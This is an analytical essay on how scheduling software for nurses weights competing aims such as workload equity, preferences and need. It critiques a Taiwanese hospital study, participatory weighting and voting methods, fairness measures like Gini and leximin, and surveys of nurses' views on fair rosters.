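Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted sum before the scheduler can compare rosters, and on a real ward those weights help decide who gets Sunday off. People usually choose them by hand, and Kletzander and Musliu call such weights "hand-crafted" in *Dynamic Weight Setting for Personnel Scheduling with Many Objectives*. In the nurse rostering competition, the organisers chose the weights, and contestants could take them as given. Ceschia and colleagues set a penalty of 30 points for breaking the limits on consecutive working days, but only 15 for breaking those on consecutive shifts of the same kind.

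### Six people choose for 156 nurses

Shia and colleagues describe how the 671-bed Fu Jen Catholic University Hospital in New Taipei City, Taiwan, chose its weights. They also tried other weights on the same rosters. The study covers 156 nurses in eight departments, from intensive care to geriatrics. Of these nurses, 42 were novices with less than three years' experience, 78 had three to ten years, and 36 had more than ten. Managers made the rosters by hand from January to June 2023 and used the scheduler from July to December.

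Four nurse managers and two clinical informaticists, who specialise in hospital data and software, agreed on the weights.

| Aim | What the scheduler measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Workload equity | How unevenly shifts fall across nurses | 0.30 |
| Preferences | Share of shift requests not met | 0.25 |
| Skill mix | Distance from the target mix of junior and senior nurses | 0.20 |
| Compliance | Breaches of the rules on consecutive shifts, rest and overtime | 0.15 |
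| Efficiency | Understaffing and overstaffing | 0.10 |

Equity and preferences receive 0.55 of the total weight, so managers who set the weights don't necessarily put the budget first. But the six people who set these weights included no staff nurses or patients, even though Shia and colleagues say the results validate the "stakeholder co-design process".

Patients depend mainly on the skill-mix and efficiency aims. Once the hard minimums are met, the efficiency aim penalizes one nurse too many as much as one too few.

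The weight on compliance probably has no effect. The compliance rules are also hard constraints, so every roster the scheduler compares should have the same perfect compliance score. The choice then depends only on the other four aims, with effective weights of about 0.35, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.12.

Each month, a 13-person committee reviewed warnings about unfair shift allocation. Eight members were nursing managers, enough for a majority, and the rest were two IT staff, an ethicist, a legal adviser and one elected nurse. Shia and colleagues don't mention the committee having any part in choosing the weights.

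### Before and after the scheduler

| Measure | By hand | With the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of scheduling work per month | 32 | 6 |
| Error rate | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Variation in workload | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Nurses' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Managers' satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Variation in workload is the standard deviation of nurses' number of monthly shifts divided by the average. If nurses averaged 20 shifts a month, a value of 0.18 would mean that they typically differed from the average by 3.6 shifts, and 0.09 would mean 1.8 shifts.

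Novice nurses seem to have gained the most. Shia and colleagues use the disparate impact ratio, a group's share of a burden divided by its share of the workforce, so 1 means a proportional share. Under manual rostering, novices were 26.9% of the nurses but had 42.1% of the recorded night shifts, a ratio of 1.56. With the scheduler, the ratio fell to 1.02. The ratios for weekends, overtime and consecutive nights fell from 1.35–1.43 to 1.01–1.04. Managers had also met more of the experienced nurses' preferences (76.2%) than of the novices' (68.4%). With the scheduler, that gap closed, and every group had at least 87% of its preferences met.

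Shia and colleagues call this "leveling up" because no group did worse on preferences. But someone still has to work the unpopular shifts. In their table, novices' night shifts fell from 69 to 49, while everyone else's rose from 95 to 130.

The table gives novices exactly 69 shifts before and 49 after in all four categories, from nights to overtime, which would be a remarkable coincidence. It also lists only 164 night shifts in the first six months, less than one per night across eight departments, so it can't be a full count of the shifts nurses worked. The article doesn't explain what the table does count, and elsewhere it treats the 69 as a number of novice nurses, although the hospital had only 42. Shia and colleagues share their data and code only on request. Until someone checks the counts, the ratios are weak evidence that the scheduler removed the bias against novices.

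The fall in scheduling time is too large to be due to chance, but the study can't show how much of the other improvement came from the scheduler, because it had no control group of wards that kept rostering by hand. The hospital also trained all the nurses and set up regular fairness reviews, so managers may have shared out the night shifts better partly because someone was now counting them. The study didn't measure patient outcomes.

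The results also conflict on legally required rest. The article says the scheduler guaranteed 100% compliance with hard constraints, including the minimum rest between shifts, but it also reports an average of 0.7 rest violations per roster with the scheduler, down from 8.4. Managers may have caused the remaining violations by editing finished rosters, but the article doesn't say so.

In interviews, 18 of 24 nurses credited the fairer rosters to the system's objective design, not to managers' goodwill. But four managers and two informaticists had chosen the high equity weight. Eleven of the 24 nurses described some remaining tension over rosters that put equity ahead of a strong personal preference.

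### The same months with different weights

Shia and colleagues reran the scheduler on the 48 monthly rosters from July to December (one per department per month) with seven sets of weights. When they changed one weight, they usually adjusted the others in proportion. The weights below are rounded.

| Setting | Equity weight | Preference weight | Variation in workload | Preferences met | Quality score |
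|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 84.6% | 82.1 |
| Less equity | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 81.4% | 74.2 |
| More equity | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 79.3% | 79.8 |
| Less preference | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 76.2% | 76.4 |
| More preference | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 78.3 |
| Efficiency first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 74.8% | 71.6 |
| All equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 80.7% | 77.5 |

The share of preferences met ranged from 74.8% to 89.1% across the weight settings. Managers scheduling by hand had met 72.4%, so a hospital that used the software but put efficiency first could have granted hardly any more requests than before. Workload varied more than twice as much under the least equal setting as under the most equal one.

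However, the table doesn't show what happened to skill mix or staffing, the two aims that matter most to patients. The efficiency setting looks worst on every measure shown, but the table leaves out the one thing that setting was meant to improve. The "less equity" setting gave preferences more weight than the default did, yet it met fewer of them and shared the work less evenly. Skill mix or staffing must have improved under that setting, unless the scheduler failed to find the best rosters.

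The default weights have the highest quality score, and Shia and colleagues take this as support for the six people's choice. But they never define the score. If it is a weighted sum that uses the default weights, the default rosters should score highest almost automatically, because the scheduler built them to do well on that sum. A team that preferred efficiency could have made its own weights look best in the same way.

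The article also gives two different figures for the share of preferences the default meets over the same six months, 88.1% in the main results and 84.6% here. That 3.5-point gap is almost as large as the 4.5-point gap between the default and "more preference". The two figures may measure slightly different things, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

No alternative setting passed the study's test of being about as good as the default, although the article says that "more equity" did. To pass, a setting had to come within five percentage points of the default on preferences, and the 95% confidence interval for its difference in workload variation had to stay within 0.02 either way. "More equity" differed by 5.3 points on preferences, and its interval for workload variation reached 0.03, though in the direction of a more even workload.

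The boldest claim, that shifts remained fair to novices "regardless of weight settings", goes further than the test supports. The disparate impact ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 in all seven settings, but the equity weight never fell below 0.20, two-thirds of its default value, so the test can't show what would happen at 0.05 or zero. The ratios also compare novices with everyone else as groups, so they can hide large differences between individual nurses.

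Shia and colleagues' fairness module only raises a warning for the committee to review. They call it a hard constraint on bias, but the ratio isn't among the hard constraints they list. A more likely reason for the steady ratios is a second scoring formula, which has penalties for unfair weekends and nights (100), unmet preferences (50) and uneven workloads (30). Shia and colleagues describe these penalties as separate from the five weights but don't explain how the two formulas fit together. If the penalties stayed the same in all seven settings, they still pushed the scheduler towards fairness when the equity weight was low.

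The article describes the seven settings as "prespecified", meaning that the researchers chose them before seeing any results. *A Transparent and Fair Nurse Scheduling Decision Support System* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the abstract that the team submitted in March 2026, does not mention the comparison. An abstract can leave things out, so the omission doesn't show that the team added the comparison later, but readers have only the team's word that it chose the settings in advance.

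The comparison is good evidence that weights matter to nurses. It is poor evidence that these six people chose the best ones.

### Adjusting the weights until staff accept the roster

A Japanese water utility judged its weights by the rosters they produced. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a scheduler for 14 staff at a water purification office in Suita, near Osaka. The office has used it since May 2026. The developers tried sets of weights on the office's own data and consulted the staff member who prepares the rosters. They settled on a set once operational staff judged the resulting rosters acceptable.

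The weights range from 1 to 400,000. If colleagues' holidays off in a month differ by more than one day, the scheduler adds 400,000 penalty points for each extra day. It adds only 1 point for each day with one manager present instead of the preferred two, so a missing second manager on all 245 days of the test period would add 245 points. In practice, fairness over holidays therefore has strict priority, though the formula looks like a weighted sum.

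With this method, people don't have to say what a weight of 0.30 means. They point out what is wrong with a roster, and the developers adjust the weights. The method is biased towards whoever reviews the rosters. Kobayashi and colleagues don't report how many staff judged the rosters or whether any of them disagreed, and eight of the 14 people on the roster are section chiefs or higher. Staff may also accept a roster because it resembles the old one.

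People also can't object to the weight of an aim that the formula leaves out. For example, the program reads a file of requested days off but doesn't use it, although it does schedule around leave that the office has already entered. The planner estimates that making a monthly roster now takes two to three hours instead of 12 to 18. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the other 13 people got better shifts.

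### Asking people to compare options

A hospital can also work out someone's weights from their choices. In the earlier example, a manager who prefers roster C to the cheaper roster A values avoiding a refusal at more than €500. If she switches to A once the cost of C rises from €5,000 to €8,000, she values avoiding one at less than €1,000, and further comparisons narrow the range.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used this method for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but it can favour wealthier areas, where many donors are. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend who should get each donation, and asked the people involved how it should balance need against distance.

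Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, poverty rate, the date of their last donation and other factors. A program then searched for the weights that best predicted the participant's answers. In a second session, most participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor directly, as they might in a survey.

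The two methods could produce different weights for the same person. One employee favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule, but gave more weight to travel time in the paired comparisons because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She eventually chose the weights from the comparisons. Similarly, a head nurse might put fairness first in a survey but, when shown two rosters side by side, choose the one that saves her phone calls. Whoever designs the questions can therefore influence the weights.

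The learned weights can also be wrong. On 50 new comparisons, they predicted up to 94% of a participant's choices, but only 56% for one volunteer, barely better than chance. Her own rule predicted 80%. Another participant rejected his learned weights although they predicted 90% of his answers, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

Language models could skip the questions and infer weights from how people describe their needs, which is one of the tasks in *ASTOR*. This risks rewarding forceful writing. A nurse who writes that she "desperately" needs Friday off might get a higher weight than a colleague who has a better reason but asks politely.

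### Learning from past rosters

A hospital may already have years of rosters that show what its planners preferred. Tjhay reports in a master's thesis that planners at Dutch hospitals often ignore the optimiser in their scheduling software and make the roster by hand. The software company ORTEC suspected that the planners were following wishes or rules that nobody had entered into the program, so it decided to use machine learning to look for them in past rosters.

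Ben Said and Mouhoub (2024), in *Machine Learning and Constraint Programming for Efficient Healthcare Scheduling*, generate new rosters from patterns in old ones and measure success by how little the new rosters differ from the historical data. This is a reasonable test of whether the program has learned how planners made rosters, but it doesn't show whether they should have made them that way.

If the Taiwanese figures are right, a program trained on the manual rosters would learn to give novices about 42% of the night shifts. A roster that gave them their proportional 27% would count as less accurate. The program also can't distinguish a nurse who never works Sundays because she cares for a sick parent from one who never works them because she is the planner's friend.

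Old rosters also reflect what was possible at the time. If a ward was always short of staff, its planner may have refused requests that she would gladly have granted with two more nurses. A program that infers weights from those rosters could therefore give requests less weight than she would.

At 412 Food Rescue, a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had used recently. An algorithm that learned from past decisions would have copied this pattern, which the charity wanted to change. The participants in *WeBuildAI* instead made new choices about hypothetical organisations.

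### Giving each group a vote

Different people's weights still have to produce one decision. Lee and colleagues represented each of their 23 participants with a computer model based on that person's weights and had the models vote. For every donation, each model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda rule turns the ranks into points. With three recipients, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

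On a ward, three groups might rank rosters A, B and C like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | C | B | A |
| Patients' representatives | C | A | B |
| Managers | A | B | C |

If each group has one vote, C wins with four points, against three for A and two for B. But if managers have 46 votes out of 100, nurses 30 and patients' representatives 24, A wins with 116 points, against 108 for C and 76 for B, even though nobody has changed their mind about the rosters. With voting, someone has to decide how much each group should count instead of how much each aim should count.

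In Pittsburgh, the participants chose the weights themselves. All but one thought voting power should depend on people's roles, and the final shares were the averages of their proposals. The charity's staff got 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group divided its votes equally among its members, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes out of 100, while each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. Participants gave staff the most votes because staff ran the operation and knew it best, an argument hospital managers could also make for themselves.

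The people who ate the food had no vote, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them. Patients would be in a similar position. Participation was voluntary and took several sessions, and only 15 of the 23 participants completed them all. On a ward, nurses with small children or second jobs might be the first to drop out.

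The researchers tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of them to poorer areas, while the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But this was a simulation, and dispatchers may have had good reasons for some of the longer trips. *WeBuildAI* also doesn't include a comparison with an algorithm that used only the staff's weights, so the improvement may have come from using any algorithm rather than from letting everyone vote.

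Participants said that the process made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still thought the algorithm was fair. A hospital that publishes each group's weights should expect some reactions like hers.

Lee and colleagues think participants would find it almost impossible to manipulate such a system, because each model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. This is less convincing for a ward, where the same people work the same kinds of shifts every month. A nurse whose contract excludes weekends loses nothing by voting for a low weight on sharing weekends fairly. In the Taiwanese hospital, novices were 42 of 156 nurses, so with one vote each, their colleagues could have outvoted them and left them with the nights. Lee and colleagues suggest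 limiting such votes by principles that everyone accepts, but someone then has to decide what those principles are.

There is no standard procedure for choosing the weights. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes participatory projects that vary widely and have no shared set of principles. Open debate can work for a system with high stakes, but it is slow. According to Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild*, the United States replaced its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in December 2014, after more than a decade of unusually public debate and planning. A ward can't wait that long for next month's roster, but it can use the same weights for years, so nurses and patients' representatives could debate them once and revisit them occasionally.

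## How bad shifts are shared among nurses

The preference weight in Taiwan applied to 156 nurses as one group, with a single percentage for preferences met. But if a ward needs six nurses on Sunday, giving one nurse the day off means another has to work. A high weight on preferences doesn't determine which nurse gets the day off.

### Equality, equity and need

Suppose Anna, Ruth and Clara all want the same Sunday off, and the ward can spare only one of them. In the last three months the ward has granted one request from Anna and four each from Ruth and Clara. Ruth has covered for sick colleagues five times, and the other two never have. Clara's father comes home from an operation that weekend, and nobody else can look after him.

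Equality means giving everyone the same share, so Anna gets the Sunday. Equity means rewarding people for what they contribute, which favours Ruth. A rule based on need favours Clara.

Uhde and colleagues take this division from the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who argued that the right rule depends on the group's purpose. In his view, equity suits a group that exists to be productive, and need suits one that exists for its members' welfare. A ward has to look after its patients and keep its nurses well, so Deutsch's argument doesn't settle which rule it should use. The terms can also be confusing because hospitals often write "equitable" when they mean equal. Shia and colleagues, for example, use "workload equity" to mean equality.

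Sharing duties equally requires a way to measure each person's share. In the rostering program that Meier and colleagues built for physicians, a fair share is proportional to the number of days a person is present multiplied by her employment rate. Suppose three physicians share eight night duties over 28 days. One works full-time, one works half-time but could be on duty on any day, and one works full-time but is on leave for 14 days. Their shares are in the ratio 28 to 14 to 14, so they get four, two and two nights. If the half-time contract instead gave the second physician more days off, the program would count those days as absences and ignore her employment rate, to avoid reducing her share twice.

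Two nurses can also work the same number of bad shifts and mind them differently. The Japanese scheduler in *A Two-Stage Scheduling Method for Nurse Scheduling and Its Practical Application* (2025) penalises each nurse's night shifts between Friday and Monday if she has more than the average:

penalty = weight × (her nights − average nights)

The weight is 5 for nurses who prefer to have Saturday and Sunday off together, and 1 for everyone else. If the average is three nights, a nurse who works five adds 10 points in the first group and 2 in the second. The scheduler therefore tends to give the extra nights to people who mind them less, which is sensible as long as nobody exaggerates their preferences.

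### Four ways to score the split

Suppose now that Anna and Ruth are the only nurses, and the scheduler has found three possible rosters. In the first, it refuses none of Anna's requests and eight of Ruth's, written (0, 8). The second is the reverse, (8, 0). In the third, it refuses five requests from each nurse, (5, 5).

If x₁ to xₙ are the numbers of refused requests for n nurses, the usual measures are:

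- total = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- worst-off nurse = the largest x
- spread = the largest x − the smallest x
- Gini coefficient = the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j ÷ (2 × n² × the average x)

The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, compares every person with every other. If one nurse works no bad shifts and another works 8, the differences add up to 16, because the formula counts the pair in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 2² × 4, where 2² is the number of nurses squared and 4 is their average number of bad shifts, gives 0.5, the highest value possible with two people. In a large group, the coefficient can come close to 1.

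| Refused requests (Anna, Ruth) | Total | Worst-off nurse | Spread | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A scheduler that minimises a weighted sum of refusals never chooses the even split. If each of Anna's refusals adds a points and each of Ruth's adds b, the three rosters score 8b, 8a and 5a + 5b. The first two scores average 4a + 4b, so at least one of them is lower than 5a + 5b for any positive weights. A scheduler that minimises the refusals of the worst-off nurse chooses (5, 5), which has two more refusals in total.

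When a schedule is judged by its total across all nurses, one nurse's excellent roster can make up for another's terrible one. Smet and Vanden Berghe propose the worst-off rule for this reason in *A study on fairness objectives for nurse rostering*. Constantino, de Melo and colleagues tested a scheduler of this kind on 248,640 benchmark problems in *A Heuristic Algorithm For Nurse Scheduling With Balanced Preference Satisfaction*. On average, it left a smaller gap between the best and worst individual rosters than a version that minimised the total.

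But the worst-off rule would also choose (7, 7) over (0, 8), which spares Ruth one refusal and gives Anna seven more. A compromise is to square each nurse's refusals before adding them up, much as the Yamanashi scheduler does with many of its violations. Then (0, 8) scores 64, (5, 5) scores 50 and (7, 7) scores 98, so the scheduler accepts two extra refusals for an even split, but not six extra.

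The worst-off rule also rates (8, 0) and (8, 8) as equal. A stricter version called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst-off nurse, and so on up the list. Spread and the Gini coefficient have a worse problem, because both give (8, 8) a perfect score and rank it above (1, 2). *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) points out the same flaw in matching kidney donors with patients, where the Gini coefficient is also perfect if nobody gets a kidney. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) says all such measures have a fundamental weakness, which is that equality and fairness are different concepts.

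A Gini figure also depends on what the hospital counts. If Anna and Ruth each make ten requests and the ward refuses one of Anna's and three of Ruth's, the Gini coefficient is 0.25 for refused requests but only about 0.06 for granted ones. Shia and colleagues report that their Gini coefficient fell from 0.24 to 0.13 and treat this as confirming the fall in workload variation from 0.18 to 0.09. But the Gini coefficient can't exceed about 0.58 times that measure of variation when both are calculated from the same numbers, so the two results must come from different sets of numbers.

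None of these measures helps a nurse who makes no requests. The five people in the German care team who made none had no refusals, so they get a perfect score by this count.

### Taking turns

If the ward uses (0, 8) in May and (8, 0) in June, Anna and Ruth each have eight refusals over the two months. If it uses (5, 5) both times, they each have ten. Taking turns is just as equal and leads to fewer refusals, but it works only if somebody remembers in June who had the eight refusals in May, and if a month with eight refusals is bearable.

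Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, show how a scheduler can take past assignments into account. In their main example, one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another has taught 3.5, and the university must now divide three more between them. Fairness equals 1 minus the ratio of the gap in their course totals to the total number of courses.

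| New courses (first, second lecturer) | Fairness of this semester alone | Fairness including the past |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

A scheduler that considers only the present semester always splits the courses evenly, so the gap of five courses between the two lecturers never closes. One that counts past workloads gives the first lecturer no courses this semester and half a course the next, which closes the gap, and then splits the work evenly. On a ward, this second scheduler would give priority at Easter to a nurse who lost out over Christmas, and the Easter roster would look unfair to anyone who hadn't seen the Christmas one.

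The ward must separately decide how long past work should count. Torres and colleagues suggest multiplying it by a factor below 1 for each period that has passed. With a factor of 0.5, last semester's courses count half and those from the semester before count a quarter. They describe lower factors as compensating for old unfairness faster. If the university splits all new courses evenly, the score reaches 0.99 after 26 semesters with a factor of 0.9, but after two with a factor of 0.25. The score rises because the old courses count less, even though the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than his colleague and hasn't been given a lighter load to make up for it.

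The order of past rosters also matters. In a test with five invented nurses and a factor of 0.65, Torres and colleagues gave the scheduler the same past rosters in two opposite orders. They measured fairness as the least satisfied nurse's score divided by the most satisfied nurse's. The new roster scored 0.5 when the recent rosters had been fair. It scored 0 when they had been unfair, because the scheduler was still making up for them.

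Their scheduler can also plan ahead. In another example, one of two lecturers will be on sabbatical for the last two of four semesters, so the scheduler gives her every course in the first two, and both lecturers end up with four courses. By the same logic, a nurse about to go on maternity leave would work all the night shifts before she left, which some nurses would find outrageous. Meier and colleagues' rule avoids this by reducing a nurse's fair share for the days she is absent.

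A nurse who joined last week has never worked a Christmas on the ward, so a scheduler that equalised lifetime totals would give her the bad shifts until she caught up with colleagues who had been there for twenty years. Some of those colleagues might approve. In *Developing nurse and midwife centred rostering principles using co-design*, a manager described established staff who felt they were owed Friday evenings off and that it was the young people's turn to work them. Novices in Taiwan seem to have worked more than their share of nights under this kind of informal seniority. Counting shifts only from the day the newest nurse arrived would spare her from having to catch up, but it would also erase any credit other nurses had built up from earlier bad shifts.

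A fixed rotation needs no record of who has worked the bad shifts, because everyone works through the same sequence. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) studies how many extra workers this requires for rosters such as those of bus and rail crews. A fixed rotation also can't take account of personal circumstances, such as those involving Clara's father.

### What healthcare workers call fair

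In a 2020 study, Uhde and colleagues interviewed three nurses, aged 24, 29 and 57, from different wards of one retirement home. When asked about fairness in general, all three wanted equality. One said it was a "no-go" for a colleague to have one weekend off when another had three.

Their answers changed when the conversation turned to particular conflicts. The same nurse had complained about a colleague who worked only mornings because of her children, but when the interviewer asked how to deal with such arrangements, she decided this one was fair. She also thought a doctor's appointment should take priority over a trip to the hairdresser. None of the three suggested that a nurse should get time off as a reward.

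Three people can't show what healthcare workers in general think, so the researchers followed up with an online experiment. The 51 participants all worked shifts, 48 of them in Germany and three in Austria. They included 39 qualified nurses and 11 nursing assistants, divided almost equally between hospitals and old people's homes. Participants first described in their own words what fairness in shift scheduling meant to them. Twenty-five mentioned only equality, 11 only need and 11 both. The researchers couldn't classify the other four answers, and nobody mentioned equity.

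Each participant then judged 18 short scenarios in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. One of the two might have a claim based on need (a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding), equality (few recent wishes granted or few weekends off) or equity (having stood in for sick colleagues or worked exhausting shifts). Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the process from 1 to 7.

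| Argument | Average fairness when it won | Average fairness when it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equality | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Equity | 4.11 | 4.99 |

Need comes first in both columns because decisions based on it seemed fairest and decisions that overrode it seemed least fair. So people who define fairness as equality still tend to want a specific conflict settled by need.

The differences are modest, though. Decisions based on need scored half a point higher than those based on equality, and even decisions that ignored a need scored slightly above the middle of the scale. The scenarios also made need easy to judge, because participants knew that the appointment was real and important, whereas on a ward they would have only their colleague's word for it.

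For half of the participants, "the system" made the decision, and for the others the two colleagues made it together. Joint decisions scored 4.84 and the system's decisions 4.33. Uhde and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their test statistic implies that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, above the usual limit of 5%. The comparison also favours joint decisions, because the two colleagues reached agreement in every such scenario. One participant remarked that an agreed result is "logically" fair.

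Uhde and colleagues conclude that software should share out weekends and granted wishes equally, and should let the nurses concerned settle clashes by explaining their needs to each other. If they can't agree, the ward could draw lots or reward whoever has been more flexible. Rewarding flexibility takes more bookkeeping than it seems to, because the ward has to decide how much a clash lost three months ago counts compared with one lost five years ago, and whether a part-time nurse, who can step in more easily, earns as much credit for it as a full-time one. Drawing lots avoids these decisions, and one participant would do it whenever a colleague "always insists on his free time".

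### The cost of proving a need

A rule based on need can permanently give some nurses the lowest priority. One of the three interviewed nurses remembered colleagues telling her that she was young, had no other obligations and could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row. She said they treated her like a robot that wasn't allowed a private life. Uhde and colleagues connect this with "family backlash", the resentment that can arise when employers make allowances for parents. The nurse, who had no children, still thought it fair in principle to decide by need, but she minded her colleagues assuming that she had no needs.

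In the Australian co-design study, a nurse without children had worked every Saturday and Sunday for two months. She said she had family and friends she wanted to see too, but "we kind of get pushed to the end of the queue".

In *Needs-Based Justice*, the philosopher David Miller asks whether there is a clear line between needs and preferences, and whether the greatest need should always come first. Suppose Clara's father needs her every weekend. If the greatest need always wins, she gets all four weekends of the month off and Anna gets none. If the ward instead shares weekends in proportion to need, Clara might get three and Anna one. Clara would then have to find someone else to look after her father for one weekend, but Anna could see her friends.

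Some needs are also harder to reveal than others. Suppose Ruth has an appointment for fertility treatment, and a colleague wants the same day off for her son's school play. The colleague can mention the play to anyone. Ruth's reason is very private, but if she tells the planner only that it is "personal", it may sound weaker than the play and she may lose the day.

Checking the reasons makes this worse. Requiring a doctor's letter would catch a nurse who invents appointments, but honest nurses would have to produce letters too. The hospital could ask its occupational health service to confirm that a reason is serious and tell the planner nothing else. That would protect Ruth's privacy, but her colleague would have to accept a refusal without an explanation, which the nurses interviewed by Uhde and colleagues wanted. The researchers suggest that two people in conflict disclose their reasons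 step by step, and only as far as they choose. This works best between colleagues who trust each other, because a nurse who dislikes the other person has a reason to give up the day rather than disclose more.

Some nurses want their manager to know about their family lives. One nurse interviewed for *I Am Not Just a Nurse* thought her supervisor should know what her husband did, how many children she had and who looked after them. Then, if the babysitter let her down, she could ask to change shifts without explaining everything from the beginning. But she was describing a supervisor who cared about her, and she might not want the same facts in a scheduler's database, where other managers could read them for years. Knowing about nurses' families also doesn't settle every dispute, since nurses with children compete with each other for days off in the school holidays.

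A few days off each month that need no reason, like the "impossible" days for physicians in internal medicine, would be enough for Ruth's appointment but not for Clara's weekends.

### Managers and staff disagree about the same rosters

The co-design study surveyed 688 nurses and midwives on 14 wards in Victoria, Australia, along with the wards' 14 unit managers and 13 roster managers. Some questions covered redeployment, where a nurse arrives for her shift and has to work on another ward.

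| Question | Unit managers | Nurses and midwives |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff usually get the shifts they request? | 100% yes | 60% yes |
| How easy is it to swap shifts? (0 to 100) | 70.9 | 46.5 |
| How fair is redeployment? (0 to 100) | 72.5 | 34.6 |

The managers said they tried to be fair, and there is no reason to doubt them, but some staff suspected them of giving the best shifts to their friends. Managers look at the ward as a whole, while nurses compare their own rosters with those of colleagues whose shifts they envy. The same people may also have their requests refused repeatedly. Only 37% of midwives said that the ward usually supported their requests, compared with 46% of nurses, and 31% of midwives had to move to another area at least once a week, compared with 5% of nurses.

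One respondent gave another explanation, saying that the same people have to move each time "because we do not complain". If that is right, a manager who judges fairness by the number of complaints will think the ward is treating its nurses fairly.

Refusing a nurse's request also affects her colleagues and patients. More than half of the staff (55%) said they had taken personal leave in the previous six months because the ward couldn't meet their requests. One nurse described calling in sick after a refusal, which left her colleagues short-staffed and their patients neglected. A roster with two fewer refusals may therefore be worse for everyone if the remaining refusals all fall on one nurse, who then stays at home.

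The 91 nurses and midwives in the study's workshops wanted every nurse to be guaranteed a share of her requests, and they wanted a planner for nights and redeployments so that the same people didn't always get them. A guarantee protects the worst-off nurse without requiring everyone's roster to be equally good. One participant liked the idea of basing the guarantee on contracted hours. This would work better than guaranteeing a percentage of requests, because if half were guaranteed, a nurse who wanted three days off could ask for six to be sure of getting three.

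Letting the team negotiate is another option. In a British trial described in Timewise's *Improving nurses' work-life balance* (2019), teams discussed how each nurse preferred to work, as well as requests for particular days. The share of nurses who felt that the roster met their preferences rose from 39% to 51%, and the share with a strong sense of collective responsibility rose from 16% to 36%. However, making the roster took longer.

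Hospitals' written rules give managers and staff little help in settling such disagreements. *e-Roster Policy* (Drake, 2017), which the co-design study cites, reviews 46 roster policies from the United Kingdom's public health service. All 46 list fairness as an objective, but none defines it, although 23 have a section of definitions. Only 15 include any way of measuring it, such as the number of approved requests or Christmas shifts per person. Copying may be part of the reason, since 12 of the policies share at least half their text with others.

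Drake found that in practice the policies treat fairness as equality, especially in granting requests and annual leave. Ward managers often try to balance equality with what people deserve and need, and Drake worries that detailed rules will leave them less discretion to do so. But the nurses in Victoria who suspected favouritism would probably want managers to have less discretion.

The policies also don't specify which nurses to compare. One ward could grant each nurse two requests a month and another ward six, and both would treat their own nurses equally.

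## Ethical arguments about whose claim should prevail

Rules about equality, need and turn-taking compare nurses with one another, so they don't settle whether a nurse or her patients should lose out when the ward is short of staff.

Suppose that three months ago a ward promised Ruth, a nurse, a weekend off for her sister's wedding. On the Friday a colleague falls ill, which leaves five nurses for Saturday's 20 patients. That still meets a legal ratio of one to four, like Queensland's, but the ward plans for six. None of her colleagues can cover the shift. The wedding is far away, so if Ruth works on Saturday she loses the whole weekend.

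### Wishes, interests and claims

Wanting something more doesn't necessarily give a person a stronger claim to it. *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) argues that if we judged the urgency of claims only by people's preferences, we would reach conclusions that strongly conflict with our intuitions. It gives the example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He may want the monument more than food, but he has a weaker claim to other people's help in building it than to their help in getting enough to eat. Similarly, a nurse who would be heartbroken to miss a football match doesn't have a stronger claim to the day off than a colleague who calmly asks for it because she is having an operation.

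Somebody has to choose an objective standard of importance, and their own preferences may shape the choice. For example, a planner may rank weddings above concerts only because she likes weddings. Scanlon himself found the reasons for preferring an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, stays closer to each person's own outlook. He defines a person's true interests as what she would prefer if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong medicine because he thinks it is the best one, his true interest is in getting the right one. A nurse might likewise ask for six nights in a row to get a long break afterwards, but change her mind if she knew how tired she would be by the sixth. Harsanyi would normally let adults make their own mistakes,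 unless the damage to them would be intolerable or they would seriously harm others. A nurse's exhaustion can harm her patients, so a hospital has a reason to refuse those six nights even if she knows how tired she will be.

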